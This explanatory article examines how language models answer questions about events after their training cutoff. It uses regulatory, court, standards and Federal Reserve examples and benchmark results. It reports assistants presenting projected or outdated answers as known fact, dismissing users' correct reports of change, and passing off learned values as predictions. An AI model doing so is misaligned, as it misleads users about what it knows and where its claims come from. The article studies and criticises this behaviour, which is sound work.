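# How language models project past trends into confident errors about events after their training cutoff

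## Knowledge cutoffs and projected answers

Large language models are the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers train each model on a huge collection of documents that ends at some date. People then use the model for a year or more, and ask it about laws, officeholders, prices and court cases that may have changed since that date. A model without the answer may continue a trend from its training data, or assume that nothing changed, and present the result as a known fact. Researchers count false results of this kind as hallucinations, a general term for plausible falsehoods that a model produces with confidence. Sometimes the guess is correct, which makes it harder to detect that the model was guessing.

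### Where a model's knowledge ends

During pretraining, the main stage of training, software feeds the model passages of text and adjusts its internal numbers, often billions of them, so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as an approximation of the distribution of language in the training text. The model captures which statements tend to occur and how they tend to continue. A shorter stage, post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions. According to *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025), developers rarely make major updates to a model after that, because further training is often impractical and can damage what the model learned earlier. They release a new model instead.

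A model's *training cutoff* is the date after which its training data includes no material, or almost none. It can differ from the *stated cutoff*, which the developer publishes, and from the *self-reported cutoff*, which the model gives (often wrongly) when a user asks for it. Researchers can also test for a *measured cutoff*, the date after which the model's accuracy on dated facts falls sharply.

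Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), a reference page for developers, gives June 2026 as the end of the model's training data. Anthropic released the model on 1 September 2026 and will not retire it before 1 September 2027, so its knowledge was two months old at release and will be at least fourteen months old at retirement. The page also lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, which for Fable 5.1 is also June 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of its training data. That data includes some material about the five months in between, but less than about earlier periods.

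A stated cutoff is therefore best read as a warning. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) says that a cutoff is meant to tell users when outputs may become unreliable, and does not guarantee that the model knows nothing about later events. Knowledge of a particular subject can also stop well before the published date, because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) tested RedPajama, a model whose training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, and found that it fitted the 2019 versions of much-edited articles best. They give the example of a layperson who asks for tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, without realising that its version of the tax code dates from 2022.

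A *post-cutoff question* is one whose correct answer depends on something that happened after the model's training cutoff. A model can answer it fluently because predicting text does not require a record of the event. The training data contains thousands of accounts in which an agency proposes a rule, collects comments, publishes a final version and defends it in court. Given the start of a new account, the model can continue it with the usual next step.

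Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to some false statements even when the training text has no errors. Their simplest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, told it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The outcome of a pending rule does follow a pattern, so a guess about it will be right more often than a guess about a birthday, and readers will find it easier to believe.

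### Four responses to one question

Suppose that an invented regulator, the Solvents Safety Board, proposed a limit on workers' exposure to a solvent in January 2025 and stopped taking public comments in April. A model's training cutoff falls in June 2025. In March 2026 a user writes that a colleague has mentioned a final rule, and asks whether the board has really finalised it. The model might respond in any of these ways:

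| Response | Possible wording | Condition for its being true |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "My information ends in June 2025, when this was a proposal. I don't know whether the board has finalised it." | None: it is true whatever the board did |
| Persistence answer | "The rule is still a proposal, and the board is reviewing the comments." | Nothing has changed since June |
| Projected new development | "Yes. The board published the final rule on 12 November 2025, and it took effect on 1 February." | The board acted, and on those dates |
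| Denial | "No, there is no final rule. Your colleague may be thinking of the January proposal." | The colleague was wrong |

*Abstention* means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. *Trajectory extrapolation* means answering a post-cutoff question by continuing a trend, schedule or habit from the training data. A *persistence answer* is the simplest form and assumes that the last known state still holds. A projected new development extends the trajectory further by adding events. Denial usually starts from the same assumption as a persistence answer, but the model also treats the user's report of a change as a mistake, which may lead the user to drop correct information.

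Models vary widely in how often they abstain. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and told them to write "I don't know" instead of speculating. On events after the last sharp drop in each model's accuracy, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of the questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b declined 32%, and Google's small Gemma 3 4B declined 13%. The remaining answers were mostly wrong, but the benchmark does not separate outdated statements from invented developments.

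Clear examples of persistence answers are easier to find. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for intervention. The model relied on older, less protective US thresholds and expressed no doubt about them. The European Union had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, four months after the model's measured cutoff. The same error can also occur in law. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) builds test questions from statutory provisions that legislators amended after the cutoff, so that the old text yields the wrong answer.

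*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, documents the problem in consumer products. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. In late May, a month after Pope Francis died, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named him as the current pope, and Copilot's answer included the date of his death. When asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea "a misconception" and suggested that the user was thinking of science fiction films, although two astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station after their spacecraft malfunctioned.

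A training cutoff may not explain these errors. The assistants could use *retrieval*, in which a search supplies documents to the model before it answers, and the EBU traces some outdated statements to old sources and others to misreadings of current ones. The pope and blood-lead examples show that models present outdated information without warning. Neither answer contains an invented institutional development, so the examples don't establish how often models make up the next event.

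### Why a projection is hard to notice

The invented date of 12 November is much harder to catch than a dead pope named as the current one, which a reader who follows the news will notice. A model that projects the board's final rule can name the board's actual chair and governing statute, and choose a date that fits the usual interval between the end of comments and publication. A reader who checks the chair, the statute or the interval will find no error. The rule itself was not issued, but agencies seldom publish a notice to say so. The reader has to search the official register, find nothing, and then decide whether the rule doesn't exist or the search missed it.

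A precise date makes a projected answer more convincing because it reads like something the model has looked up. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs are often "overconfident and specific", as when a student writes "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn", and they argue that the usual tests reward such guesses.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests one reason models might give this kind of answer about famous institutions. Anthropic's researchers found a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active by default and leads the model to decline questions. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, activates a "known entities" feature that suppresses this circuit, so the model answers. The model declined to answer about an unknown name, Michael Batkin, but when the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features,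 it consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when the model recognises a name but has no further information. A large regulator would partly fit this description, since the training data contains plenty of text about the agency but nothing about its latest decision. This extension is conjecture, because the published examples concern people and do not involve a cutoff.

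Phrases such as "I know" and "I predict" carry some information about whether a model is recalling or projecting an answer, but a reader cannot rely on them without testing the model that produced them. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested such phrases with multiple-choice questions about dated US economic facts. Each candidate value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once with an admission of guessing. GPT-5 chose the guessing version for every fact from after its measured cutoff. Llama-3.3-70B chose the knowing version for 22% of such facts, although its accuracy in that period had fallen to chance. When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if it were a date in the past, its claims to know the outcome dropped from 39% of answers to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. It was therefore presenting as predictions values that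 it had evidently learned in training.

### The arithmetic of added detail

A projected answer usually contains several events, and its chance of being true shrinks with each one. Take the solvent rule again, and suppose that at the training cutoff the board has a 0.8 chance of finalising its proposal. If it does, the rule has a 0.8 chance of surviving a court challenge. If the rule survives, it has a 0.8 chance of taking effect on time. Because each figure is conditional on the step before, the chance of the whole story is their product:

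0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The remaining probability belongs to the other ways in which events could go:

| What happens | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The board does not finalise the rule | 0.2 | 0.200 |
| The board finalises it and a court strikes it down | 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.160 |
| The rule survives but takes effect late | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 | 0.128 |
| The rule survives and takes effect on time | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 0.512 |

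A model that gives the most likely outcome at each step will produce the story in the bottom row. This story is a good guess because it is much more likely than any other row, but stating it as fact is poor reporting because it is true only about half the time. For the story to be true nine times in ten, each step would need a probability of about 0.965.

Adding an exact date makes an answer far less likely to be right. Suppose the best guess at the publication day has a one in ten chance of being correct if the rest of the story is right. Including it lowers the probability of the full answer from about 0.5 to about 0.05.

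Assistants commonly choose their words with some randomness, which makes errors more likely. If a model produced each of the four stories as often as the table warrants, it would be right only when it produced the one that matched events. The chance of that is the sum of the squared probabilities, or about 0.34. Different users would also receive different accounts of what happened to the same rule, much as Kalai received three birthdays.

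### When a projection is an error

Projection is reasonable when a user asks for a forecast, such as what the board will probably do, and a model with thousands of past rules in its training data may produce a good one. It is also reasonable in a *flagged answer*, which the model labels as a projection from older knowledge and not a known fact. For the solvent rule, a flagged answer might read: "In June 2025 this was a proposal. The board usually finalises within a year, so a final rule is likely by now, but I have no record of one." The user learns more from this than from a bare abstention and still knows what to check.

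*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its instructions for generating training material, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers to questions about invented events. The worse answer is always a fully confident invention. If the event is dated before the model's stated cutoff, the better answer says that no record exists and may add a vague, clearly labelled hypothesis. If the event is dated after the cutoff, the better answer only explains that the date is too late for the model to know about it.

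When a model presents a projection without flagging it, and nobody asked for a forecast, the answer is poorly *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match the share of such answers that prove correct. A model that gave the solvent story a 51% chance would be well calibrated if about 51 of every 100 such stories came true. If it states all 100 as fact, it sounds nearly certain of each one, but about 49 are false, even if the solvent story turns out to be true.

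Stating a projected answer as fact is also dishonest. "The board published the final rule on 12 November" implies that the claim comes from a document about the publication. The model had no such document, so even if the date is right by luck, the answer misrepresents where the information came from. Persistence answers, which assume that little has changed, can mislead in the same way because they are so often correct. In the numerical data that Qian and colleagues assembled, choosing the value closest to last month's gave the right answer for 47% of facts. They excluded those facts from their measure of knowledge because answering them correctly is not evidence that the model remembers anything.

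Applied strictly, this standard would require a warning on every statement about the present, even that Paris is the capital of France, because all such statements rest on older information. Users would soon learn to skip the warnings. A model should instead flag an answer according to how likely the fact is to have changed since the cutoff. A proposed rule whose comment period has closed needs a flag after a few months, because a decision is the next step, while the capital of France doesn't need one. The difficult cases are like the question about lead in workers' blood, where the user asks for medical guidance and nothing in the wording suggests that a legal limit may have changed.

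## Projecting the next step of a regulator, a court and a standards body

The Solvents Safety Board is fictional, so a projection about it can't be checked against a real outcome. With a real institution, we can take the public record up to a supposed training cutoff, continue it in the most natural way, and compare the result with what the institution did. The examples here are a European law, a doctrine of the US Supreme Court and a set of American encryption standards. They show how the error arises, but they don't measure any model's performance, since none of them includes a model's answer. They also can't show how often projections fail, because they were chosen for their surprising outcomes and leave out the many times an institution did what everyone expected.

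### A start date in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules apply in stages. Bans on a few uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The heaviest obligations concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for most of these systems.

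Suppose a model's training cutoff is October 2025, and an employer asks it in September 2026 whether the high-risk rules apply yet. Its training data contains the date in the statute, two earlier stages that began on time, and many articles advising companies to be ready by August 2026. In July 2025, a Commission spokesman had also ruled out a pause. The model would naturally but wrongly answer, "Yes, these obligations have applied since 2 August 2026."

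The answer combines two kinds of extrapolation. Like a persistence answer, it relies on the law being unchanged, but because the law contained a future date, it also claims that a new event has happened. The model only has to change "will apply" to "have applied". The same thing can happen with any scheduled change, such as a new tax rate or the end of an official's term. If the model goes on to describe the first inspections under the high-risk rules, it is inventing developments outright.

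The EU moved the start date shortly before it arrived. The Commission published its Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), on 19 November 2025. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, Parliament endorsed it on 16 June, and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it on 29 June, according to *EU AI Act*, a client note from the law firm Shumaker. The adopted text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is dated 8 July. The law firm Cooley reports that it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old start date.

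Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk systems embedded in products begin on 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope, instead of in August 2027 as the original Act required. The regulation's recitals, which set out its reasons, cite delays in technical standards and in national authorities' preparations. Some of those delays were public by October 2025, so a careful forecaster could have seen a fair chance of postponement. But no document yet reported that a postponement had happened, while thousands gave the August date.

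A later cutoff would have changed the natural answer to the employer's question:

| Supposed cutoff | Latest development on record | Natural answer in September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The Act's own timetable | The obligations have applied since 2 August | False |
| January 2026 | A proposal to postpone them | Either "they apply" or "the EU postponed them" | Depends on the guess |
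| Late May 2026 | A provisional agreement that still needed formal votes | The EU postponed them | True, but still a projection |

In the last row, the model's answer would happen to be correct. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reported in May that Parliament and the Council still had to adopt the agreement and intended to do so before 2 August. If they had missed that deadline, the old date would have stayed in force, at least for a time.

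A model with the January cutoff could also guess correctly that the Omnibus had passed but misdescribe it by reciting the proposal. The Commission had wanted the obligations to start once it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. The final law instead starts the obligations on those dates. It also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and amends a machinery regulation that the proposal's title does not mention. Proposals usually change before adoption, so a projection copied from one is most likely to be wrong in its specific details, which also make it sound authoritative.

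### The Supreme Court after *Kisor*

Courts don't revise legal doctrines on a timetable, so a model projecting a court's next decision has to rely on how the court handled similar questions. From 1984, *Chevron* deference, a doctrine named after a Supreme Court case, required US federal courts to accept a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. A related doctrine, *Auer* deference, applied a similar rule to an agency's reading of its own regulations. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (June 2019), the Supreme Court declined to overrule *Auer* but narrowed it. Judges now had to try every ordinary tool of interpretation before calling a regulation ambiguous. Even then, they could defer only to an official position that drew on the agency's expertise and reflected its considered judgment. Chief Justice John Roberts cast the fifth vote for keeping the doctrine.

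In May 2023 the Court agreed to hear *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which herring fishing companies challenged a rule that made them pay for government-required observers on their boats. They asked the Court to overrule *Chevron* or at least limit it. Suppose a model's cutoff is November 2023 and a law student asks it a year later what the Court decided. The model could follow the pattern of *Kisor* and answer, "In June 2024 the Court declined to overrule *Chevron* but limited it to genuinely ambiguous statutes." It might add that Roberts wrote the opinion and stressed respect for precedent. If it did not connect the question with the pending case, it might give the plain persistence answer that courts still defer to agencies under *Chevron*.

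The Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024. Roberts wrote the opinion, so a student who checked only the author would have found the projection correct. The majority held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, but said that earlier decisions relying on *Chevron* remained good precedent. A model that guessed the overruling could still go wrong by adding that those decisions were no longer good precedent.

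Better clues were available in November 2023. Roberts had written separately in *Kisor* that the decision did not address *Chevron*. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, another of the five who kept *Auer*, had died in 2020, and the more conservative Amy Coney Barrett had taken her seat. The Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016. Many lawyers expected the doctrine to fall. Someone making an explicit forecast would have had to weigh these facts against *Kisor*, and a reader could then have judged the reasoning, which an answer in the past tense leaves out.

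A much simpler method is to predict that the Court will always overturn the lower court's judgment, which it does in roughly two thirds of the cases it decides after full argument. This rule is right about both *Kisor* and *Loper Bright*, but the Court kept the doctrine at issue in *Kisor* and abolished the one in *Loper Bright*. A model could therefore score well on a test of which side won and still misstate the law.

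Predicting an overruling requires a different base rate, meaning the share of comparable cases in which the event occurred. Past cases can support a confident projection in either direction, depending on which ones the forecaster counts as comparable. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) uses a list of 154 Supreme Court decisions from 1954 to 2025 that explicitly overruled earlier ones. That is about two a year, out of the dozens of cases the Court decides annually. *Chevron* looked safe by that rate, but most of those cases involved no request to overrule a precedent, whereas the Court had chosen *Loper Bright* to consider such a request.

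### Three punctual encryption standards and a late one

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a much more regular record between 2022 and 2024, when it was choosing encryption methods that should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. In July 2022 it selected four at once, which NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* lists as CRYSTALS-Kyber, CRYSTALS-Dilithium, Falcon and SPHINCS+. Kyber lets two computers agree on a secret key. The other three produce digital signatures, which prove who sent a message.

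In August 2023, NIST published three draft Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS 203, 204 and 205) based on Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+. The public had until 22 November to comment, according to Industrial Cyber's *NIST seeks comments on three draft FIPS documents covering post-quantum cryptography*. NIST (2024) announced the final versions of all three on 13 August 2024, just under twelve months after the drafts.

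Suppose a model's cutoff fell in December 2023, after the comment period. If asked about these standards in late 2024, it could correctly project from NIST's stated plans that the final versions had come out that year.

In early 2026, an engineer might ask a model with a September 2024 cutoff whether NIST has finished the Falcon standard. NIST had selected Falcon along with the other three. A 2023 NIST presentation used the number FIPS 206, and the institute planned to release a draft in late 2024. The natural answer, which adds the usual year from draft to final standard, is that NIST published FIPS 206 in late 2025. The model could also supply the algorithm's correct new name, FN-DSA, which appears in Design & Reuse's *NIST Releases First 3 Finalized Post-Quantum Encryption Standards*, a copy of the August 2024 announcement.

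NIST published no such standard in 2025. In a talk that year, *FIPS 206 Status Update*, Perlner said that the draft was "basically written, awaiting approval" and that NIST expected to release it soon. NIST's web page *PQC Standardization Process* (2017), updated in June 2026, still describes FIPS 206 as in development. Prest's *Falcon without floating-point* (2026) called it "future FIPS-206" in August. The encryption software maker wolfSSL wrote in a post, *wolfCrypt Now Supports Native Falcon anticipating FN-DSA Standardization*, that even the first public draft had yet to appear.

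NIST has also been slow to standardize its next choice, HQC. It selected HQC in March 2025 as a backup for Kyber that relies on different mathematics, and expected a draft within about a year. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) reports that NIST still listed the standard as under development in October 2026.

| Algorithm | Selected | Public draft | Final standard |
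|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber (FIPS 203) | July 2022 | August 2023 | August 2024 |
| Dilithium (FIPS 204) | July 2022 | August 2023 | August 2024 |
| SPHINCS+ (FIPS 205) | July 2022 | August 2023 | August 2024 |
| Falcon (FIPS 206) | July 2022 | Planned for late 2024 and missed | In development, August 2026 |
| HQC | March 2025 | Expected around March 2026 | In development, October 2026 |

An institution's past behavior can support one projection and mislead on the next. The first three rows amount to a single observation of a one-year interval, because NIST drafted and published those standards together. Falcon also differs from the others in using floating-point arithmetic, a way of handling fractions in which computers round their results. This matters when writing a standard, and Perlner's talk lists it among the special challenges. By the time of the talk, however, the text was nearly finished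 but lacked approval. Neither the arithmetic problem nor the lack of approval could be predicted from past publication dates.

People extrapolate from the same habits. Mattsson (2025) complained on NIST's public mailing list about the agency's practice of issuing a single draft followed soon by a final version, and asked for more time and more drafts for Falcon and HQC. Kelly (2025), in *Quantum-Ready FN-DSA (FIPS 206) Nears Draft Approval from NIST*, reported that the Falcon draft had been submitted for approval on 28 August 2025. Kelly projected a final standard in late 2026 or early 2027, based on earlier timelines. That now looks too early, but Kelly presented it as a forecast, so readers could revise it as the delay grew.

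PQC Mandate Tracker's web page *NIST IR 8547* falsely lists the algorithm as "standardized in FIPS 206 (October 2024)". There is no evidence that a model wrote the entry, so it does not count as a recorded model error, but it looks just like one because the FIPS number is right and the date falls two months after the real standards came out. A model that searches the web before answering could also repeat the false date and cite this page as its source.

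### An outdated answer about lead in blood

Recorded model answers about named institutions are harder to find than reconstructions like these. Pęzik and colleagues obtained one from Llama 3.1 70B, a persistence answer about lead in factory workers' blood. The model used thresholds from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) that are far above the limit of 15 micrograms per decilitre that the EU adopted in February 2024.

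OSHA's general standard, from 1978, requires an employer to remove a worker from lead exposure after a result of 60 micrograms, or an average of 50 over several tests. A worker at 15 is far below both, so a reader who relied on the American standard might see no reason to act.

The training cutoff may not be the whole explanation. OSHA's thresholds were still federal law, so they were the right ones for an American factory. A model trained a year later might have used them too, because its training data contained more about US rules than European ones. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask models trained before and after February 2024 about a factory in a named EU country and compare their answers. Pęzik and colleagues use the case as an illustration and do not claim to have measured how often it happens.

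The model could have given a better answer from its training data, because the European Commission had proposed the limit of 15 micrograms in February 2023, eight months before the measured cutoff. It could have answered that the EU was planning a much lower limit and might have adopted it since. Users would still have needed to check that answer, because the final directive allows a transitional limit of 30 micrograms until the end of 2028.

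Pęzik and colleagues warn that access to a search engine may not solve the problem, because a model can fail to recognise that such a question is time-sensitive, or its search can return incomplete results.

The error about the dead pope in the EBU's study also concerns an institution and is also a persistence answer. Published examples in which a model makes up a regulator's or court's next decision appear to be rarer, partly because of how researchers choose their questions. For LLMLagBench, a test of where models' knowledge ends, Pęzik and colleagues drew about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports and kept about a fifth of them. They rejected questions that a model could answer from a regular schedule or an earlier report, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021. This makes sense in a test of knowledge, where a lucky guess would look like a memory, but it also removes many of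 the questions that a model is most likely to answer by projection. Researchers have studied interest-rate decisions and amended statutes more systematically, since both provide a series of dated changes with clear right answers.

### Overruled precedents in supplied texts

Zhang and colleagues' study of overruled precedents tests whether a model can find an overruling in a long document, so it does not measure the error in the *Chevron* example. The researchers collected 236 pairs, each made up of a Supreme Court decision and the earlier case or cases it overruled. They gave five models the full text of the later decision (median length 17,607 words) and asked each model three questions about every pair.

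One question asked which case or cases the decision had overruled, and the model had to name all of them. Another named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier, to which the correct answer was always "true". The remaining question swapped the names and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, which is impossible. For the two questions that named both cases, the models could choose "true", "false" or "unknown". Their accuracy was as follows:

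| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the real overruling | Rejected the impossible one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |

These results show little about post-cutoff questions because the model was given text containing the answer, so it made no difference whether the decision was in its training data. GPT-5 denied 55 real overrulings, each time with the opinion that contradicted its answer in front of it. A model answering a post-cutoff question from memory has no such document.

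GPT-5 also did worse on older decisions, the opposite of what a training cutoff would cause. It named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of decisions from 1954 onwards, but for only 35% of those from before 1882. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the unfamiliar language and citation styles of older opinions, and to training data in which most legal texts are modern.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" for 131 of the 236 real overrulings, which lowered its score because the supplied text contained the answer. On a post-cutoff question without a document, "unknown" would often be the best answer. A model's abstention rate in this test is therefore a poor predictor of whether it would answer "unknown" if asked, without a document, what happened to *Chevron* after its training cutoff.

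One of the recorded errors resembles a projected ruling. When asked which case *Garland v. Washington* (1914) had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, a real case that the Court did not decide until 1925, so *Garland* could not have overruled it. Both cases were about a century old, so the mistake had nothing to do with a training cutoff.

The study is more relevant to retrieval. If a search supplies the *Loper Bright* opinion, the cutoff no longer prevents a correct answer, but the model still has to read the opinion properly. The best of these 2025 models missed at least one overruled case in more than a quarter of the decisions. Newer models may do better, but users still have reason to check the passage an answer relies on.

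A test of post-cutoff behaviour would have to withhold the opinion from the model. Researchers could take a model whose training data ends before June 2024, tell it that the date is now late 2024, and ask whether courts still defer to agencies under *Chevron*. They would then count abstentions, persistence answers, unflagged projections and flagged projections separately. The test would also need precedents that the Court was asked to overrule but kept, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by saying that every challenged precedent had been overruled. Zhang and colleagues' list contains only explicit overrulings, so it leaves out these precedents, as well as cases such as *Kisor* that only narrowed a doctrine.

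## Federal Reserve decisions and economic figures

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, sets a target range for short-term interest rates and reviews it at eight scheduled meetings a year. It can raise the range, lower it or leave it unchanged, and it publishes the date and size of every change. Researchers can therefore question a model about hundreds of decisions, including the uneventful ones they would miss if they picked only surprising cases.

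Assuming no change and continuing a trend can lead to opposite errors. The Federal Reserve's *Open Market Operations* page lists cuts of a quarter of a percentage point in September, October and December 2025, which lowered the target range from 4.25–4.50% to 3.50–3.75%. The range set from 30 July 2026 was again 3.50–3.75% (Federal Reserve, 2026). If a user asks for the current range in August 2026, a model whose training data ends in August 2025 will give a figure that is too high if it assumes no change. The same assumption will give the right answer if the training data ends in December 2025, but a model with that cutoff will give a figure that is too low if it continues the run of three cuts.

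### Four prompts for each fact

FinDendro, a benchmark by Qian and colleagues, covers 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026. It has more questions about the years since 2021, the period in which current models' knowledge tends to end. Models answer without searching. The correct answer is always the first published value, because economic agencies often revise their figures.

Every fact appears in four prompts. For inflation in June 2023, they are:

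| Prompt | What the model must do | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | State the inflation rate in June 2023 | 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4% |
| Recall | Recall the rate from memory, or admit to not knowing it | Each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess |
| Predict | Predict the rate for June 2023 | Each value twice, once as a known outcome and once as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | Assume that today is 31 May 2023, then predict the rate | The same as for Predict |

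The value prompt tests which questions a model can answer, while the recall prompt measures what it presents as knowledge. An answer counts as flagged if the model picks a value and labels it a guess. The model cannot abstain without giving a value, because every option includes one.

Questions about the Federal Reserve offer three options (raised, lowered or unchanged) rather than four values. For a month after the training cutoff, "unchanged" is a persistence answer, while "raised" or "lowered" projects a new development. Qian and colleagues report how often models were right and how often they claimed to know, but not which wrong options they chose. The results can therefore show that models guessed without flagging it, but not which of the two kinds of error they made.

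### Removing the reward for persistence

A model can do well on economic questions without remembering anything about the month it is asked about. The Fed left rates unchanged in 78% of the 333 months in the benchmark, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would score 78%. The figure is high partly because the Fed schedules only eight meetings a year, which leaves at least four months without one, and it seldom changes rates between meetings.

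Qian and colleagues use *balanced accuracy* to remove this advantage. They calculate the share of correct answers separately for months with a rise, months with a cut and months with no change, then average the three shares. A model that always answers "unchanged" gets every unchanged month right and every other month wrong:

(1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.33

A model that always predicts no change would be right in 78% of months, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.33, the same as picking one of the three outcomes at random. If a model also recognised half of the rises and half of the cuts, its balanced accuracy would double to 0.67, while its ordinary accuracy would rise only to 89%. Balanced accuracy gives more weight to the months in which rates changed, which are also the months in which an outdated answer does harm.

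Numerical facts need a different control. The four candidate values lie about one typical monthly change apart, so if a figure moved by less than half that distance, choosing the candidate closest to last month's value gives the right answer. Qian and colleagues leave these facts, 47% of the 1,893 numerical facts, out of their measure of knowledge. The June 2023 question would stay in, because inflation had been 4.0% in May and the closest candidate was 3.4%, but the correct answer was 3.0%.

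| Kind of fact | Facts in the benchmark | Facts left after the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly economic figures, such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price | 1,353 | 715 |
| Month-end share prices of 50 large companies | 540 | 292 |
| Federal Reserve decisions | 333 | 333 |
| Total | 2,226 | 1,340 |

A random guess is right a quarter of the time on the numerical facts left after the control and a third of the time on Fed decisions, or about 27% overall. Always repeating last month's value or answering "unchanged" would score only about 8%, because it is wrong on every one of those numerical facts.

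A high score doesn't prove that a model remembers the answers. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also be right by extrapolating a trend, and that their control removes only the simplest strategy of this kind. Between June 2004 and June 2006, for instance, the Fed raised rates by a quarter point 17 times in a row. Anyone who knew about the first few rises and expected more would have predicted most of the later ones correctly. A stricter control would also exclude numerical facts that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's change.

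The answer options cluster around the true value, so a question about an interest rate in 2026 reveals the approximate rate to a model whose training data ends in 2024. The model only has to choose among nearby figures, so the test can't measure how far off its answer would have been without the options.

### Locating the end of a model's knowledge

To estimate a measured cutoff, Qian and colleagues start with a model's accuracy on controlled facts from 2015 to 2020, a period that its training data should cover well. They then set a threshold halfway between that accuracy and chance:

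threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy in 2015–2020 − chance)

If a model scored 67% in 2015–2020, its threshold would be 47%, halfway between 27% and 67%. The measured cutoff is the last quarter in which the model's accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold. A similar rule dates the end of the model's claims of knowledge to the last quarter in which it makes them at least half as often as it did in 2015–2020.

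Some results depend on the choice of the halfway point as the threshold. With a threshold one third of the way up from chance, the cutoffs of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 move by at most one quarter. But the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims grows from one quarter to six, so the one-quarter gap deserves little weight.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave models a date and asked them to recall which way that month's outcome went. Three small models answered for every period but were no more accurate than chance, so Jia assigned them no cutoff. A test that counted answers without checking them would have wrongly credited these models with knowledge of those periods. For the larger models, the measured cutoff came up to eight months before the date the developer stated.

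### Claims of knowledge after the measured cutoff

On facts from after their measured cutoffs, the four large models in FinDendro score at chance or a little above it, but they differ in how often they claim to know the answer. The last three columns of this table cover only controlled facts from after each model's measured cutoff, using the claims from the recall prompt:

| Model | Measured cutoff | Claims of knowledge end | Stated cutoff | Later facts | Share disclaimed | Accuracy on disclaimed facts |
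|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 | 231 | 100% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | None published | 231 | 96% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | 415 | 97% | 32% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | 629 | 78% | 27% |

GPT-5's disclaimers cover nearly two years after its stated cutoff, which is good evidence that a model can separate events it learned about from later ones. But the prompt made the task easier by offering an explicit way to admit ignorance, which an ordinary question about interest rates does not. Qian and colleagues also caution that results may differ for free-form statements of knowledge.

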